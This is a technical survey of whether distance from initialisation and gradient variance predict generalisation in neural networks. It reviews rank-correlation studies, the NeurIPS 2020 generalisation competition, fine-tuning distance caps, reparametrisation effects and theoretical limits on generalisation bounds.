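Dziugaite and colleagues found that norm-based measures did better than the others when only the learning rate changed. This seems to contradict the earlier study, in which distance from initialisation had a coefficient of −0.718 for learning rate, equivalent to an average sign-error of 0.86.

The two papers may not contradict each other. The later paper's text doesn't specify which norm-based measures did well, and different norms can give opposite results. In the earlier study, the parameter norm had a positive coefficient of 0.174 for learning rate, so norms measured from the origin could do well while distance from initialisation does badly.

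If the distances did do well in the later study, there are many differences in design that could be responsible.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Dziugaite and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rates for SGD | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Optimisers | SGD with momentum, Adam, RMSProp | SGD with momentum |
| Dropout | 0 to 0.5 | none |
| Weight decay | 0 to 0.0005 | none |
| Batch size | 32 to 128 | not varied |
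| Depth | 2, 4 or 8 blocks | 2 to 6 blocks |
| Width | 192 to 768 channels | 200 to 400 channels |
| Training-set size | not varied | 6,250 to 50,000 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | separate | combined in the main analysis |
| Loss used for stopping | estimated from 100 minibatches | computed on the whole training set |
| Small differences in the gap | kept | removed |

The range of learning rates is a plausible explanation. At rates ten times lower and without dropout, the distance should depend less on random movement and more on the patterns the network had to learn. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Dividing by √m can't be the explanation, because networks that differ only in learning rate have the same number of training examples.

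Later results suggest that the stopping rule matters as well. Nakai and colleagues trained Network-in-Network models with the same learning rates as the earlier study, but for 100 epochs instead of stopping at a common loss. The coefficient of distance for learning rate was only −0.092. It was −0.682 for their ResNet and −0.339 for a simple three-layer convolutional network, so the architecture also makes a large difference.

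### What this implies for gradient variance

Nakai and colleagues provide the closest equivalent of this test for gradient variance. They measured sign-errors for both gradient variance and distance, but published them only as charts. They did publish numerical values for the rank correlations for single hyperparameters, and these show how much an average can hide.

| Coefficient with the ordinary generalisation gap | Learning rate | Weight decay |
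|---|---|---|
| Final gradient variance, simple network | 0.315 | −0.182 |
| Final gradient variance, ResNet | 0.518 | −0.304 |
| Final gradient variance, Network-in-Network | 0.035 | −0.198 |
| Distance, simple network | −0.339 | 0.188 |
| Distance, ResNet | −0.682 | 0.132 |
| Distance, Network-in-Network | −0.092 | 0.070 |

Final gradient variance was related to generalisation even though its Ψ, averaged over all the hyperparameters and architectures, was almost exactly zero. It usually predicted the effect of the learning rate correctly and the effect of weight decay wrongly. Distance from initialisation did the opposite in all three architectures.

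The coefficients for weight decay have the opposite sign to those of Jiang and colleagues, which were 0.432 for gradient variance and −0.669 for distance. For gradient variance, unequal training loss is again a likely reason for the difference, since when Nakai and colleagues varied only weight decay, networks with a lower final loss tended to have a larger generalisation gap.

These coefficients also limit how well gradient variance could do in the worst case, because the largest sign-error can't be smaller than the average. For the ResNet, a coefficient of −0.304 means an average sign-error of 0.65 across changes in weight decay. Before any noise filtering, the robust sign-error must therefore be at least 0.65, which is worse than a coin flip.

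The same reasoning applies to the networks that Jiang and colleagues stopped at a common loss. On SVHN, gradient variance had a coefficient of −0.186 for dropout, so its average sign-error for changes in dropout was 0.59. On CIFAR-10, none of its average coefficients was negative, so how bad its worst case was cannot be determined from them.

The criticism of averages therefore matters more for gradient variance than for distance from initialisation, which had already failed as a predictor on average. Gradient variance looked moderately reliable on average, but it still needs a worst-case test with several seeds per setting and equal training loss.

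## Evidence beyond small image classifiers

Much of the evidence from other tasks and architectures is about measures related to gradient variance and distance from initialisation, such as the Fisher information and the norm of the weights. The correlation between these related measures and generalisation often changes sign from one set of networks to another. The best results for distance come from fine-tuning, where limiting how far the weights move can reduce overfitting.

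### The 2020 competition

In 2020, Jiang and colleagues ran a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS to find a complexity measure that works across architectures and datasets. Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number, meant to be larger for networks with larger generalisation gaps. Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, count 550 networks in eight tasks, each a set of networks trained on one dataset. The organisers published two tasks in full, used two for a public leaderboard and kept four for the final ranking.

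The competition was broader than the 2019 study. Its tasks included three families of convolutional network and six datasets, two of them photographs of flowers and pets. But the organisers shrank these photographs to 32 pixels, so the competition still tested small image classifiers.

The competition ranked entries by conditional mutual information, which doesn't distinguish between a measure that rises with the generalisation gap and one that falls with it. The leaderboard score was this value multiplied by 100 and averaged over the tasks. For scale, one organiser reported that the true gap with up to one percentage point of random noise added scored about 60 on the public tasks.

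Distance from initialisation was one of the competition's baselines. The official description had listed the baselines as a noisy copy of the true gap and the VC-dimension, a classical capacity measure that depends only on the architecture. But zhanyu (2020) pointed out in a post on the competition's forum, *About the weak and strong baselines*, that the starter code contained distance from initialisation, sharpness and a measure of sensitivity to the input.

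Neither the official description nor the winners' paper gives a score for distance. The best clue is a forum post by anican (2020), *sharpness measure performs well locally on public data but very poorly*. In anican's tests, sharpness scored 9.9 on the public tasks but only 0.7 on the two leaderboard tasks. Anican said the leaderboard score was worse than that of distance from initialisation, so distance probably scored above 0.7 there. That is a very low bound, since the winning entry averaged 23.9 on the same tasks.

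Natekar and Sharma (2020) describe that entry in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*. It multiplies the scatter of the network's internal representations within each class, relative to the distance between classes, by the network's error on blends of two training images from the same class. The entry averaged 22.9 on the four final tasks. The table compares it with some older measures on the public tasks.

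| Measure | CIFAR-10, VGG-like networks | SVHN, Network-in-Network |
|---|---|---|
| Winning entry | 0.00 | 32.05 |
| Sharpness | 1.77 | 15.85 |
| Product of spectral norms, adjusted for margin | 1.54 | 5.13 |
| Product of Frobenius norms, adjusted for margin | 2.84 | 4.92 |
| VC-dimension | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Even the winning entry had no predictive value on the CIFAR-10 task. Sharpness, the best type of measure in the 2019 study, also did badly there. An organiser, replying to charlesmartin14 (2020) in *explain the baseline behavior*, explained that the 2019 networks resembled those in the SVHN task and that the VGG-like networks were not available at the time. The success of sharpness was therefore partly specific to one family of networks. Final gradient variance, a weaker predictor in the same study, could well have the same problem.

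Norms also seem sensitive to batch normalisation. In *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks*, Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2020) tested the measure of noise resistance that earned them fifth place and another that combines the layers' spectral norms with the margin. The two leaderboard tasks differed only in whether they used batch normalisation, and the second measure scored 4.17 without it and 0.05 with it.

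The same forum thread illustrates why a good score would not have established distance from initialisation as a predictor of generalisation. charlesmartin14 used training accuracy as the complexity measure and scored 7.6 on the public tasks, compared with 5.5 for sharpness in the same tests. The networks all had training accuracies close to, but not exactly, 100%. In seven of the nine subgroups examined, higher training accuracy went with lower test accuracy.

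### An entry that used the change in weights

The eighth-place entry used the initial weights directly. Mežnar and Škrlj (2020), in *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning*, started with seven simple quantities, each between 0 and 1. Two of them describe how the weights changed during training:

- the share of weights that changed by more than a threshold
- the average absolute change, divided by the largest change of any weight

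Each of the seven quantities could count positively, count negatively or be left out, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Mežnar and Škrlj tried them all on the public tasks. The best combination included the share of weights that changed a lot and two quantities that describe how accuracy varies when the network trains further at different learning rates. It left out the average change.

This is weak evidence for distance from initialisation. In the published formula, the threshold is the standard deviation of the changes, so doubling every change would double the distance but leave the share the same. (The accompanying text instead describes the threshold as the standard deviation of the initial weights.) Doubling every change would also leave the average change the same, because it is divided by the largest change. Both quantities therefore describe how movement is distributed among the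 weights, not how far the network moved. The best of 2,187 combinations may also have succeeded partly by chance, since the public tasks contained only about 150 networks.

### When pooling networks reverses a trend

The public tasks also show how combining networks of different depths can make a measure appear to support a theory that it contradicts at each depth. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) analysed the 96 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and the 54 trained on SVHN in subgroups of equal depth, within which mainly the batch size, dropout and weight decay varied.

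One of Martin and Mahoney's measures was the average over layers of the logarithm of the squared spectral norm. It is related to distance from initialisation, but measures weights from the origin. According to the theory behind norm-based bounds, networks with larger norms should generalise worse. But within the subgroups, networks with larger spectral norms usually had higher test accuracy. When all the SVHN networks were pooled, larger norms went with lower accuracy, consistent with the theory.

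This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Suppose three shallow networks have norms of 1, 2 and 3 and accuracies of 90%, 91% and 92%, while three deep ones have norms of 5, 6 and 7 and accuracies of 80%, 81% and 82%. At each depth, accuracy rises with the norm. Across all six networks, the rank correlation is negative (−0.2) because the deep networks have larger norms and lower accuracy. Similarly, in the 2019 study's SVHN results, the overall correlation for distance from initialisation had the expected sign only because of depth.

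The table gives Kendall's τ with test accuracy, averaged over the subgroups. Theory predicts negative values for both norms.

| Networks | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm | Shape of the spectrum (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 0.61 | 0.07 | −0.41 |
| SVHN, Network-in-Network | 0.36 | −0.57 | −0.63 |

On SVHN, the two norms give opposite results for the same networks, so whether the results appear to support the theory can depend on which norm is used. The subgroups are also small, with only six combinations of settings in one SVHN subgroup, and the pooled trend is based on three depths (7, 10 and 13 layers).

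The last column is a measure Martin and Mahoney favour. For each layer, they take the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, where W is the weight matrix, and fit a curve proportional to λ^(−α) to the upper part of their distribution. The exponent α describes the shape of the distribution rather than its scale, so doubling all the weights multiplies every eigenvalue by four but leaves α unchanged. A lower α should indicate a better network, and within every subgroup it did. However, α shows the same paradox as the spectral norm when the SVHN networks are pooled.

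Martin and Mahoney suggest combining norm and shape measures, because norms track large changes such as depth, while shape tracks changes in the training settings. Their combined measure removes the paradox on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, its τ within subgroups is close to zero in five of six cases, so it doesn't solve the problem in general.

### Error under distribution shift

Distribution shift means that new data differ systematically from the training data, as when a network trained on photographs classifies drawings. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, tested about 40 measures under distribution shift. They used one dataset of rotated digits and two of ordinary images, and chose hyperparameters at random. For the ordinary images, they started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

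Some of the measures use the Fisher information, which is related to gradient variance. Vedantam and colleagues computed one approximate Fisher matrix on the original domains and another on the new domain, which requires images from the new domain. One measure is the difference between the sums of the matrices' largest eigenvalues, which shows whether gradients are larger on the new domain. Another compares the directions of their leading eigenvectors.

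The table shows how strongly each measure correlates with error on the new domain, using Spearman's ρ, another rank correlation between −1 and 1. Vedantam and colleagues reversed the sign of any measure that correlated negatively, so the figures don't show whether a correlation was positive or negative.

| Measure | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|
| Error on the original domains | 0.71 |
| Alignment of the Fisher eigenvectors | 0.44 |
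| Path norm | 0.39 |
| Sharpness | 0.12 |
| Difference between the sums of Fisher eigenvalues | 0.08 |

The path norm was one of the measures they had to reverse, because networks with a higher path norm tended to have lower error on the new domain, contrary to theory. Sharpness was again much less useful than in the 2019 study.

The direction of the gradients seems to matter more here than their size. This gives little support to gradient variance, which is computed on the training data alone and depends heavily on gradient size. The Fisher results are also rather uncertain, because Vedantam and colleagues used only 75 examples per matrix for the ordinary images. Error on the original domains was a much better predictor than any Fisher measure.

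### Limiting the distance in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained network on a new, usually smaller dataset. The natural reference point for measuring distance is then the pretrained weights, which already contain useful features. If the new dataset is small, moving far from these weights risks replacing those features with ones that fit only a few examples.

There are two simple ways to keep the weights close. A penalty adds a term to the loss:

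training loss + λD²

where D is the distance from the pretrained weights w⁰ and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A cap instead forbids any distance greater than r. Whenever a step takes the weights w too far, the training software moves them back towards w⁰:

new w = w⁰ + (r/D)(w − w⁰)

With r = 5 and D = 10, this halves the change in every weight.

The penalty pulls the weights back with a force of 2λD, so the distance at which they settle depends on the loss. With λ = 0.01, the penalty balances a slope of 0.2 in the training loss at a distance of 10, but a slope of 1 only at a distance of 50. A cap of 10 keeps the distance from exceeding 10 in both cases. The cap also matches the theory more closely, because the bounds apply to a region fixed before training.

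Gouk and colleagues (2020) found in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* that a cap enforced throughout training was far more effective than the usual penalty. In simple convex problems, every cap has an equivalent penalty, so the advantage presumably comes from how neural networks train or from how easy each method is to tune.

They also found that capping the maximum absolute row sum (MARS) distance worked better than capping the Euclidean distance. MARS adds up the absolute changes in each unit's incoming weights and takes the largest sum. If 100 units each change one weight by 0.1, the Euclidean distance is 1 and the MARS distance is 0.1. If a single unit changes one weight by 1, both distances are 1. A MARS cap therefore lets many units change slightly but prevents any one unit from changing a lot.

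A single cap on every layer's distance from initialisation may restrict only some layers. If three layers would otherwise move distances of 1, 2 and 10, a cap of 5 affects only the last. Li and Zhang (2021) observed this in *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks*, where a constant cap affected only the top layers. They gave each layer its own cap, which restricted the lower layers too and reduced the sum of squared distances that appears in their generalisation bound. In experiments on a dataset of indoor scenes with various levels of label noise, stronger regularisation reduced the generalisation gap.

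### Why a useful constraint can be a poor predictor

The success of distance caps is consistent with the negative correlations in the 2019 study. An experiment with caps changes the distance directly and can keep everything else the same. In the 2019 study, the distance changed because of other settings, such as dropout and the learning rate, which also affect generalisation independently of distance. Dropout could increase the distance and still reduce the generalisation gap if its benefits were larger than any harm from the extra distance.

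Capping can also remove the variation that a predictor depends on. If ten networks all reach a cap of 5, their distances are identical and can't be used to rank them, even if the cap improved every network.

A smaller gap isn't always an improvement either. Here is a made-up example of the same network fine-tuned with three different caps.

| Cap | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
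|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 70% | 1 |
| 5 | 90% | 85% | 5 |
| 25 | 100% | 80% | 20 |

The gap grows with distance, as the capacity argument predicts, but the network with the middle cap has the highest test accuracy. The tightest cap has a small gap because the network can't fit its training data. The 2019 study kept only networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly, so it had no equivalent of the first two rows.

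The benefit of a cap on weight movement may also depend on the useful features in pretrained weights, which random initial weights lack. The fine-tuning results are therefore good evidence that a cap can help after pretraining, but weaker evidence about networks trained from scratch.

### Change in outputs and forgetting

Fine-tuning can make a language model worse at tasks it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Forgetting isn't a generalisation gap, but it raises a similar question about how far a model has moved from its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *RL's Razor*, conclude that what matters is the change in the model's outputs, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

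KL = average of log(original probability / new probability)

The average is taken over answers sampled from the original model. If the original model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are unchanged, even if the weights have moved far.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and receives rewards for good ones, caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates given answers. Their explanation is that many different models can solve the new task, and learning from its own answers leads a model to a solution with a small KL divergence from the original.

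Although measured only on the new task, the divergence predicted the loss of performance on old ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives an R² of 0.96 for this relationship, so the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 (an R² of only 0.27) between the divergence and the drop in performance on other tasks, across several models, training methods and datasets. Some models with a larger divergence forgot less. The paper estimated the divergence from just 100 examples, and noise in these estimates would weaken the correlation, but it also describes the evidence in *RL's Razor* as coming mostly from synthetic tasks. The figure of 0.96 is therefore probably too high for language models in general.

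A good reason to still prefer output change to weight distance here is that forgetting is itself a change in outputs, while the effect of moving a weight depends on the rest of the network. However, Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the mechanism by which a larger divergence on the new task damages performance on old ones.

### Language models and training on each example once

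Often neither measure can be computed for a published language model, because many developers keep the training data private and rarely release the initial weights. In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for measures that need only the final weights. They studied 51 pretrained Transformers from eight families, including GPT-2 and BERT, and hundreds they trained with different amounts of data, model sizes and training settings. They compared 28 measures, applying to language models the distinction between the size of the weights and the shape of their spectrum.

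Yang and colleagues tried to predict test error instead of the generalisation gap. This makes sense for large language models, because developers usually train them on most of the data only once. Each batch is then new to the model, so the model's loss on it before the weight update is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new data from the same source.

A gap can arise only because the update fits the batch slightly better than it fits other examples. The calculation that Liu and colleagues made for one full-batch step also works for the minibatches of plain SGD. With learning rate η, batch size B and gradient variance tr(Σ), a small step lowers the expected loss on its own batch by η tr(Σ)/B more than the loss on new data. If the variance stays the same and later steps don't undo the extra fit, then

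gap ≈ number of passes × η tr(Σ) / B

With η = 0.01, a variance of 10 and batches of 100, the gap in loss is 0.001 after one pass and 0.1 after 100 passes. Lower variance still reduces the gap after one pass, but by at most 0.001.

Ranking models by their generalisation gap is of little use when the gaps are much smaller than the differences in training loss. If two language models have training losses of 2.5 and 2.4 after one pass over the data, and gaps of about 0.001, the training losses are enough to tell that the second will almost certainly have the lower loss on new text from the same source.

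The two measures could still correlate with test loss, but for different reasons. Gradient variance affects how much progress each step makes, so a correlation might reflect the speed of training instead of overfitting. Distance from initialisation usually grows during training while the test loss falls, so models that have moved further could easily have lower test loss.

The original question becomes relevant again when a model is trained on the same examples many times, as may happen when developers run short of new text or fine-tune on a small dataset. Even without repetition, a model can do well on text like its training data, with a small generalisation gap, and still do badly on a different task.

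## Changes that alter the measures but not the predictions

Suppose a network has one input x and two weights, a and b, and its output is f(x) = abx. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give f(x) = x, so the predictions and the generalisation gap are the same. But if training started at (0.5, 0.5), the first pair of weights is about 0.7 from initialisation and the second is about 9.5.

Gradient variance changes even more. Let s be the slope of the loss with respect to the output, multiplied by x. By the chain rule, one example's gradient is (bs, as), so

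total gradient variance = (a² + b²) × variance of s

The variance of s is the same for both settings because s depends only on the example and the output. But a² + b² is 2 for the first setting and 100.01 for the second, so the second has about 50 times the gradient variance.

A reparametrisation is a change of weights that leaves the network's outputs the same. Both measures change under reparametrisation, so they depend on which of many equivalent settings of the weights training reaches, and not only on the function the network computes.

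### Rescaling ReLU layers

Large networks have the same freedom. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, use the fact that multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. If one layer's weights grow by a factor of α and the next layer's shrink by the same factor, the network's outputs stay the same. The gradients of the first layer shrink by α and those of the second grow by α. If the two layers originally contributed V₁ and V₂ to the gradient variance, their new total is

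V₁/α² + α²V₂

This total has no upper limit, but it can't fall below 2√(V₁V₂).

Dinh and colleagues, who were mainly interested in sharpness, proved that any minimum of a ReLU network's loss where the curvature isn't zero has an equivalent with arbitrarily high curvature. Measures that search a small ball around the weights for the highest loss have a similar problem, because the first layer's weights can be shrunk until the ball includes a point where they are all zero and the network gives the same output for every input. If flatness instead means the volume of the region with nearly the same loss, every minimum is infinitely flat, because that region extends along an endless curve of equivalent weights. They concluded that flatness can't explain generalisation unless one also specifies how the weights represent the function.

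### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation also allows weights to be rescaled without changing the predictions. It divides the input to each unit by that input's standard deviation over the batch, so multiplying the unit's incoming weights by c has no effect on the output. The gradients with respect to those weights are divided by c, and their variance by c². Making the weights ten times larger therefore cuts their gradient variance to a hundredth. This time, rescaling can bring the gradient variance of a normalised layer as close to zero as one likes.

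Weight decay can cause such a change during ordinary training. Shrinking the weights before a normalisation step doesn't change the function, but it makes their gradients larger. *Scale-invariant Bayesian Neural Networks with Connectivity Tangent Kernel* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2022) discusses the same problem for sharpness, which weight decay increases in this way even though it usually improves generalisation. This may partly explain why gradient variance often predicted the effect of weight decay wrongly in the experiments by Nakai and colleagues.

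Merging the normalisation into the weights, as Jiang and colleagues did, avoids the problem. It replaces a weight w with γw/s, where s is the standard deviation that normalisation divides by and γ is a learned scale. With w = 2, s = 4 and γ = 1, the merged weight is 0.5. If the unit's weights are ten times larger, w is 20 and s is 40, so the merged weight is still 0.5.

But the merged network is an ordinary ReLU network, so one layer can still be scaled up and the next scaled down to compensate. Multiplying both γ and the constant that normalisation adds by ten makes the merged weight 5. The next layer then receives inputs ten times as large, so its s also grows tenfold and its merged weights shrink to a tenth. The outputs stay the same, but the gradient variance and the distance from initialisation usually change.

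### Small changes to ordinary training

Zhang and Louis argue that many measures computed from trained networks are fragile, meaning that small changes to training can alter them greatly while barely affecting test error. They tested distance from initialisation in several ways but did not test gradient variance.

**Optimiser and learning rate.** The learning curves of D/√m described earlier come from this study, and their shape depended on the optimiser and learning rate. The shape of the spectral version's curve did too. For DenseNet-121 trained on FashionMNIST with Adam, it fell and then rose sharply at a learning rate of 0.001, but changed in only one direction at 0.01. The path norm was even less stable. For ResNet-50 on the same data, its learning curve started at around 100,000 under SGD with momentum, but Adam at the same learning rate gave values near 0.1.

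When ResNet-50 kept training on FashionMNIST after reaching 100% training accuracy, Adam continued to increase both the distance from initialisation and the parameter norm, while both stayed nearly constant under SGD with momentum. The test error changed little in either case. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam amplifies the growth of the network's outputs under cross-entropy more than SGD does.

The label-noise experiments left out the Frobenius distance. The closest measure they included is the PAC-Bayes measure centred on the initialisation, which rose steeply under Adam but only slightly under SGD as the share of wrong labels increased. The version centred on the origin rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 under Adam and stayed at 12 to 13 under SGD. A network trained with SGD on clean labels therefore scored far worse on it than one trained with Adam on badly corrupted labels.

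The version centred on the origin failed to distinguish three datasets of different difficulty. It also failed when Zhang and Louis scrambled the pixels of each MNIST image independently, which destroys most of the useful information. The test error of a ResNet-50 trained with SGD rose from 2.2% to 46%, but the measure fell from 15.4 to 13.8. These experiments didn't include the Frobenius distance either.

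### An instability score

To compare measures, Zhang and Louis look at pairs of networks with the same architecture and training data whose test errors differ by at most one percentage point. If C and C′ are the values of a measure for the two networks, the instability score is

median over pairs of |ln C − ln C′|

Raising e to the power of the score gives the factor by which the measure typically differs between two equally good networks. The score was computed for three architectures on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, varying the optimiser, the stopping rule and the random seed, with seven learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1. The table gives the median score over the six combinations of architecture and dataset.

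| Measure | Score | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius distance from initialisation | 1.405 | 4.1 |
| Spectral distance from initialisation | 1.371 | 3.9 |
| Path norm | 1.073 | 2.9 |
| PAC-Bayes, centred on the initialisation | 0.965 | 2.6 |
| Parameter norm | 0.895 | 2.4 |
| PAC-Bayes, centred on the origin | 0.516 | 1.7 |
| PAC-Bayes, centred on the initialisation, noise scaled to each weight | 0.103 | 1.1 |
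| Number of parameters | 0 | 1 |

Two networks with nearly the same test error therefore typically differed by a factor of four in their distance from initialisation. Random seeds don't explain this difference. When Zhang and Louis subtracted the typical difference between seeds from the difference between networks trained with different settings, the result for distance was even higher, at 1.612.

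The score's obvious weakness is that it depends on how one writes the measure. Squaring the distance doubles its score to 2.81, which corresponds to a factor of about 17, even though the squared distance ranks networks in the same order. The score also doesn't account for how much a measure differs between good and bad networks. A factor of four would matter little if bad networks had distances a hundred times larger than good ones. The number of parameters gets a perfect score only because every comparison is between networks of the same architecture. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that stability alone doesn't make a measure good.

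Gradient variance would probably score badly on this test because it depends strongly on the loss, and the two stopping rules would often have led to different final losses. One rule ended training at 100% training accuracy and the other at a cross-entropy below 0.01.

### Two training runs with the same predictions

In a fully normalised network, two very different training runs can produce identical predictions at every step. Zhang and Louis proved this by extending earlier work by Li and Arora. The first run uses SGD with momentum, a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay. The second uses a learning rate that grows exponentially and weight decay that changes over time. After t steps,

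weights in the second run = α⁻ᵗ × weights in the first

learning rate in the second run = α⁻²ᵗ⁻¹ × learning rate in the first

where α is a constant slightly below 1. The learning rate has to grow with the square of the weights because weights that are c times larger have gradients c times smaller but need steps c times longer.

With α = 0.9995, 10,000 steps make the weights about 149 times larger than in the first run, which takes them much further from their initial values. Their gradient variance is about 22,000 times smaller. The two networks make the same predictions, but the second would rank far worse than the first by distance and far better by gradient variance. Merging the normalisation into the weights before computing either measure would remove both differences.

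Zhang and Louis tested this on a fully connected network trained on MNIST, with normalisation after every hidden layer and a frozen output layer. As they made the learning rate grow faster, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error stayed close to 10%. They didn't plot the distance from initialisation.

### Whether this matters in practice

Ordinary training may never reach the rescaled solutions. In the two-weight network, gradient descent with very small steps changes a at the rate −bs̄ and b at the rate −as̄, where s̄ is the average of s over the training examples. Both a² and b² then change at the rate −2abs̄, so a² − b² stays constant. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), where this difference is zero, training can reach (1, 1) but not (10, 0.1), where the difference is 99.99. Larger steps and optimisers such as Adam don't preserve the difference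 exactly, but an imbalance this large would still be surprising.

Dinh and colleagues accept that, among the solutions standard training finds, those that generalise well tend to be flatter. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) notes that results with sharpness measures unaffected by reparametrisation have again linked flatness to better generalisation. It also finds that both sharp and flat models can generalise perfectly on synthetic tasks.

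This reply works against artificially rescaled networks, but not against the results for Adam and SGD, which came from ordinary training runs. One can answer those results by using a measure only within a single training recipe. A related objection is that the optimiser affects which function a network learns, so a good measure *should* respond to it. Zhang and Louis agree, as long as the function has changed, but they object to measures that vary greatly while the test error and predictions stay almost the same.

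I'd make this claim less strongly than they do, since some of their changes aren't small. Replacing SGD with Adam at the same learning rate changes training a great deal, even if the test error ends up similar.

 That makes the results weaker evidence against using distance within one recipe, where someone would still have to show that it predicts generalisation.

Zhang and Louis ask researchers who propose a new measure to report how it responds to the learning rate and optimiser, to harder data or noisier labels, and to continued training after the network fits the training data perfectly. These checks are easy to run, but neither distance nor gradient variance has a full set of published results.

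### Measures that ignore scale

Another remedy is to design a measure that rescaling can't change. Kim and colleagues do this by changing each weight by a fraction of its own size instead of a fixed amount. Their measure, connectivity sharpness, is

sum over training examples, outputs and weights of (weight × slope of the output with respect to that weight)²

In the two-weight network, the slopes are bx for a and ax for b. Multiplying each slope by its weight gives abx both times, so each example contributes 2a²b²x². This is 2x² for both (a, b) = (1, 1) and (a, b) = (10, 0.1).

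Kim and colleagues compared the measure with others on CIFAR-10, using networks based on VGG-13 with 243 combinations of five hyperparameters. One of the others was the trace of the empirical Fisher matrix, which is nearly the same as gradient variance if it is computed with the dataset's own labels and the mean gradient is small. Another was the Fisher–Rao norm, which is also unaffected by rescaling. The table gives the rank correlations with the generalisation gap.

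| | Connectivity sharpness | Fisher trace | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.978 | 0.652 | 0.771 |
| Width | 0.978 | 0.922 | 0.921 |
| Batch size | 0.905 | 0.810 | 0.685 |
| Learning rate | 0.897 | 0.713 | 0.565 |
| Weight decay | 0.742 | −0.103 | 0.373 |
| **Ψ** | 0.900 | 0.599 | 0.663 |
| **τ** | 0.837 | 0.679 | 0.649 |

Connectivity sharpness ordered about 95% of pairs correctly when one hyperparameter changed, compared with 80% for the Fisher trace. The largest difference was for weight decay, which is expected if weight decay changes the scale of the gradients without changing the function. But ignoring scale isn't enough to make a measure a good predictor. The Fisher–Rao norm also ignores scale, and it did only slightly better than the Fisher trace on Ψ and slightly worse on τ.

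These correlations are impressive, but they come from one dataset and one family of networks, and the study didn't vary dropout or the optimiser. Connectivity sharpness still depends on the size of the outputs. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles every label's score without changing the predicted labels, but it quadruples the measure. Training beyond a perfect fit could therefore still increase the measure.

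Kim and colleagues also derived a scale-invariant PAC-Bayes bound. They trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, centred the prior distribution on the resulting weights, and computed the bound with the other 5,000 images. When they multiplied the weights before batch normalisation by factors from 0.5 to 4, the bound stayed between 9.07% and 9.18%, while the test error was about 4.6%. Because the prior is centred on a trained network instead of a random initialisation, the bound gives little information about how far training from scratch should move the weights.

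Distance from initialisation is harder to fix, because rescaling the final weights does not change the initial weights. One could rescale both in the same way, or take the smallest distance over all equivalent settings of the final weights. One could also scale the noise to each weight, which in the instability test reduced the typical factor for the PAC-Bayes measure centred on the initialisation from 2.6 to 1.1.

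### A bound based on functions

Zhang and Louis prefer a bound that doesn't use the trained weights at all. Let P be the probability that a network with random weights gives every training example its correct label. For two-class tasks, the bound on the error ε is

−ln(1 − ε) < [ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (n − 1)

where n is the number of training examples, and δ and γ are the permitted probabilities of failure over the choice of training set and of function. With n = 10,000, ln(1/P) = 1,500 and δ = γ = 0.01, the bound is about 14%. A dataset that random networks fit more easily has a larger P and therefore a lower bound.

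This bound ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 in the correct order of difficulty and rose steadily with label noise. In the pixel experiment with ResNet-50, it rose from 10.1% to 50.4%, close to the actual error of the scrambled version.

However, the bound depends only on the architecture and the training data, so it gives the same value to networks that differ only in batch size, dropout, learning rate, optimiser or weight decay. Those are five of the seven hyperparameters that Jiang and colleagues varied. The bound is therefore stable when the optimiser changes, even if the change affects generalisation.

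Zhang and Louis acknowledge this and two other limits. They estimate P with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes infinitely wide networks, so the estimate leaves out the features a finite network learns. The bound also applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, which may not behave like the network SGD finds. They present the bound as a point of comparison for other measures, not as a complete explanation.

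### Why no bound is tight everywhere

Gastpar and colleagues show that no bound can be tight for every algorithm and data source. To see why, suppose the training set covers half of a finite set of possible inputs, any labelling of those inputs is possible, and a network fits all its training examples. If the algorithm was biased towards exactly the right function, the network's error is zero. If instead the labels of the unseen inputs are unrelated to the network's predictions, it gets about half of them wrong, so its overall error is about 1/4.

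The network and training set can be identical in both cases, so any formula that uses only these gives the same answer for both. The best single answer is 1/8, which is off by 1/8 in each case.

Gastpar and colleagues believe this result covers Nagarajan and Kolter's work on distance from initialisation, among other bounds. They don't discuss gradient variance, but the same reasoning would apply to a bound that used only its final value.

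Knowing the training algorithm helps but doesn't remove the problem. Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm learns certain rich sets of functions well, no formula can estimate its error accurately for every source of data, even with a complete description of the algorithm. In one example with 11 labels, no estimate comes within about 0.45 of the true error more than 60% of the time, while guessing at random between the two possible errors is right half the time.

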